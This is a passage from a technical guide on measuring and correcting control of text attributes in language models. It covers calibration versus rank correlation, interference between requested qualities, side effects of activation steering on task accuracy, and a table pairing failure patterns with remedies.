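The trained model also handled opposite-direction requests about as well as same-direction ones, although its training included neither. The difference in average orthogonality between the two shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, which Chang and colleagues interpret as more independent control. However, the gap closed mainly because the model got worse at the easier same-direction requests, where orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322. On opposite-direction requests, it fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

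Two rewrites show how such side effects arise and how a model can avoid them. Asked to make a news text less formal, the trained model added adverbs and interjections, which lower the formality score. These additions lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words and raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6, even though the wording became more casual. Another request was for a text that was more formal but easier to read. Both versions of the model used longer words, which raise the grade, but only the trained one compensated by shortening the average sentence from 22.5 to 12.5 words.

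### Right order, wrong levels

A perfect rank correlation is no guarantee that a model hits any requested level. The common version, Spearman's ρ, ranks the requested levels and the received scores separately and compares the ranks. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of responses. With five responses, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and a random order gives 0 on average.

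Suppose requests for levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 receive average ratings of 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.5. The order is perfect, so ρ = 1, but no rating matches its request and the average gap is 1.14. The problem shows in the slope, which is only 0.1 per requested level. In Zhang and colleagues' slider tests on Qwen3-8B, ratings rose by 0.32 per requested step, so the average change fell 68% short, a miscalibration of 0.68.

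A miss can also come from scatter around a correct average. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, measured the two separately on a scale with ten levels. GPT-4 compared pairs of responses and picked the one with more of an attribute, such as anger. The Elo system, familiar from chess, turned these choices into ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of being picked. The researchers set evenly spaced target ratings for the ten levels and computed three measures:

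- Calibration error is the gap between the average rating at a level and its target, averaged over the levels.
- Scatter is the standard deviation of the ratings at one level, averaged over the levels.
- Relevance is how well the responses address the question, according to a GPT-4 judge.

The researchers first chose the wording that worked best for each level on each model. With these wordings, GPT-4's scatter was larger than its calibration error on all five attributes (1.07 versus 0.73 for formality). Rewording the levels could reduce the calibration error, but differences between questions would remain, so the system would also have to score and correct individual responses.

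The best wording differed by model. To reach formality level 3, GPT-4 needed the description "highly inappropriate", while Llama-2-70B needed a neutral one. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 wordings selected on the other models, its calibration error for formality rose to 1.29. These models are now old, but switching to any new model is a good reason to recalibrate.

### When a second goal enters the prompt

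A second request in the prompt can weaken control of the first quality, as Labroo and colleagues found. Their tests also help to separate the causes. They paired humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness, because people can judge the two qualities in each pair separately. For each quality, a model wrote five texts, one for each level from 0 to 4, under three conditions:

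1. The prompt requests only this quality.
2. The prompt also requests a second quality, at the same level for all five texts.
3. The prompt also requests a second quality, at a random level for each text.

A drop from the first condition to the second means that the extra request itself interferes, since the requested level of the second quality is fixed. A further drop in the third condition suggests that changes in the second quality are affecting the first. The table shows average rank correlations for short stories on 75 prompts.

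| Model and quality | Alone | Second level fixed | Second level random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-12B, clarity (with politeness) | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3-12B, politeness (with clarity) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B, humour (with persuasiveness) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Gemma's control of clarity fell sharply when the prompt also mentioned politeness. The correlation was between 0.29 and 0.39 at every fixed level of politeness, even level 0, so most of the loss came from simply adding a second request. Gemma's control of politeness fell less, but about half of that loss appeared only when the level of clarity varied, which is consistent with leakage. Qwen's control of humour barely changed, and the small drop when the second goal's level was fixed was within sampling error.

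Interference can reverse an effect. When Gemma turned structured data into text, the correlation between requested and judged clarity was only 0.15 when clarity was the only goal, and it fell to −0.25 when politeness was added at a fixed level. With both goals, requests for more clarity tended to produce text that the judge found less clear.

Before attributing such results to the response model, an evaluator should check whether the judge caused them. Labroo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare two texts at a time and presented each pair in both orders. In earlier trials, they had other judge models rank all five texts at once. In one trial, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters put the first text it read in last place 72.5% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Three people also each reviewed six of GPT-4.1's rankings, and their agreement came to 14 points out of 18.

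That review covered only texts written for a single quality, so it did not test whether GPT-4.1 can judge clarity when politeness also varies. If GPT-4.1 confuses the two, its errors would look like interference in the tested model. The tested models were also small (3 to 14 billion parameters), and Labroo and colleagues point out that larger ones may perform better.

### Measuring and correcting the leak

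For steering that acts inside the model, *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) defines interference as the average change in the qualities that nobody asked to change:

interference = average over untargeted qualities of |steered confidence − unsteered confidence|

where the confidences come from classifiers, one per quality. The tests used diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes. Steering sentiment through 50 internal features in a model called SEDD moved the formality classifier from 57.7% to 94.5%. The researchers settled on 20 features, which still gave strong control of sentiment with modest interference. An average of this kind can hide one large shift among many small ones, so the individual changes are worth reporting too.

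Making the steering directions perpendicular reduces interference between qualities, as it does with the dominant attributes in steering vectors, but does not eliminate it. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) steered a model's expression of power and coordination, two correlated traits. Perpendicular directions made the effect of one trait on the other much smaller but did not remove it. The outcome also depended on which trait the program steered first, so a developer who sees unexplained interference could try the opposite order.

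If a leak is regular, the request can compensate for it. Suppose that asking for one more level of complexity raises complexity by 0.5 and verbosity by 0.4, and asking for one more level of verbosity raises verbosity by 0.8 and complexity by 0.1. A user wants one more level of complexity and the same verbosity. If x and y are the changes to request,

0.5x + 0.1y = 1

0.4x + 0.8y = 0

which gives x ≈ 2.2 and y ≈ −1.1. The system should therefore ask for about two more levels of complexity and one less of verbosity. This works only while the effects add up in a roughly straight line and the adjusted request stays within the scale. A developer can estimate the four effects by changing one requested level at a time and averaging the scores of many responses.

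### Finer requests and damage to the task

A response that matches every requested score can still be wrong, so two recent benchmarks measure control together with the quality of the work.

SteerEval, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, makes the same target progressively more specific. In one example, the model should first express autonomy, then express it through self-directed choice, and finally use the word "self-authored". A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each response three scores from 0 to 4, for the target concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The benchmark combines them with a harmonic mean:

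3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2, and a single score of 0 makes the harmonic mean 0. A method therefore can't make up for broken text by expressing the concept strongly.

As on Gemma-2-9B, steering activations worked worst for exact wording. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score of a trained steering vector fell from 2.97 for broad personality targets to 0.86 for exact wording, while a prompt with three examples scored at least 3.25 at every level of detail. Stronger steering raised the concept score for broad targets until instruction following and fluency began to decline. For exact wording, the concept score often stayed low even when the text had deteriorated. A low concept score combined with deteriorated text suggests that the developer should change the method instead of the strength. SteerEval tests one concept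 at a time, so it does not measure interference between goals.

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked how steering affects tasks with a right answer, using Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. In one test, a response had to have a verifiable property, such as lowercase text or a single sentence, and also be coherent and address the question. Prompting succeeded 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, while the best internal steering method succeeded 28% to 39% of the time. When the response had to end with a fixed sentence, every internal method failed every time.

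Another test was to shorten the model's reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Change in reasoning length | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 50.6% |
| Prompt asking for short reasoning | −29.6% | 47.2% |
| Vector from a linear classifier | −22.8% | 33.8% |

The vector shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy by 16.8 points. The prompt shortened the reasoning more and lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. A benchmark that measured only length would show the vector's reduction as useful because it would not detect the loss of accuracy.

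Some damage appears only later in a conversation. With one steering method, Qwen3-8B made the right initial decision about using a tool slightly more often than with prompting (42.0% against 40.5%). But once the user had supplied the missing information or tool, the steered model completed the follow-up in only 16.25% of cases, compared with 24.50% for the prompted model.

Both benchmarks used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their results justify testing for damage, but they don't establish how much steering would damage a larger or newer model.

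*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) has a broader checklist of 15 metrics. It measures each side effect as the unsteered score minus the steered score, and groups the side effects into language quality, general capabilities, and safety and reliability. A developer can compute the same differences for any steering method, including prompts, by running a fixed set of ordinary tasks with and without steering.

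### Matching failures to remedies

Several failures can occur together, so it helps to check the scorers first, then the size of the change, then side effects.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer reports a match and an independent one does not | Scorer error, or steering that exploits it | Check against human ratings and keep a separate scorer for the final test |
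| Scores are in the right order but bunched together | The model responds too weakly to the request | Describe each level, give examples, or request a larger change |
| Scores overshoot in the requested direction | Steering is too strong, or the wording means something more extreme to this model | Reduce the strength or recalibrate the wording |
| The average is right but single responses vary widely | Randomness, or differences between prompts | Draw several responses and select, or correct each one after scoring it |
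| An unrequested quality moves in a regular way | The model links the two qualities | Add that quality to the goal and compensate in the request |
| Requests for opposite changes fail more often than requests for matching ones | An association between the qualities, or an unreachable combination | Test reachability, then draw more responses or train on such combinations |
| Control of one quality drops as soon as the prompt mentions another | The requests compete, even at a fixed second level | Make the changes in separate edits, or try a stronger model |
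| Control drops further when the second level varies | One quality leaks into the other, or the judge confuses them | Check the judge on mixed texts, then use perpendicular directions or compensation |
| Few side effects and almost no progress | The model copies the text or barely edits it | Count the copies and judge side effects together with miscalibration |
| Stronger steering damages the text without moving the score | The method cannot produce such a specific target | Switch to prompting, or edit the finished response |
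| All scores match but answers get worse | The goal leaves out the quality of the work | Set a threshold for correctness and compare results with and without steering |
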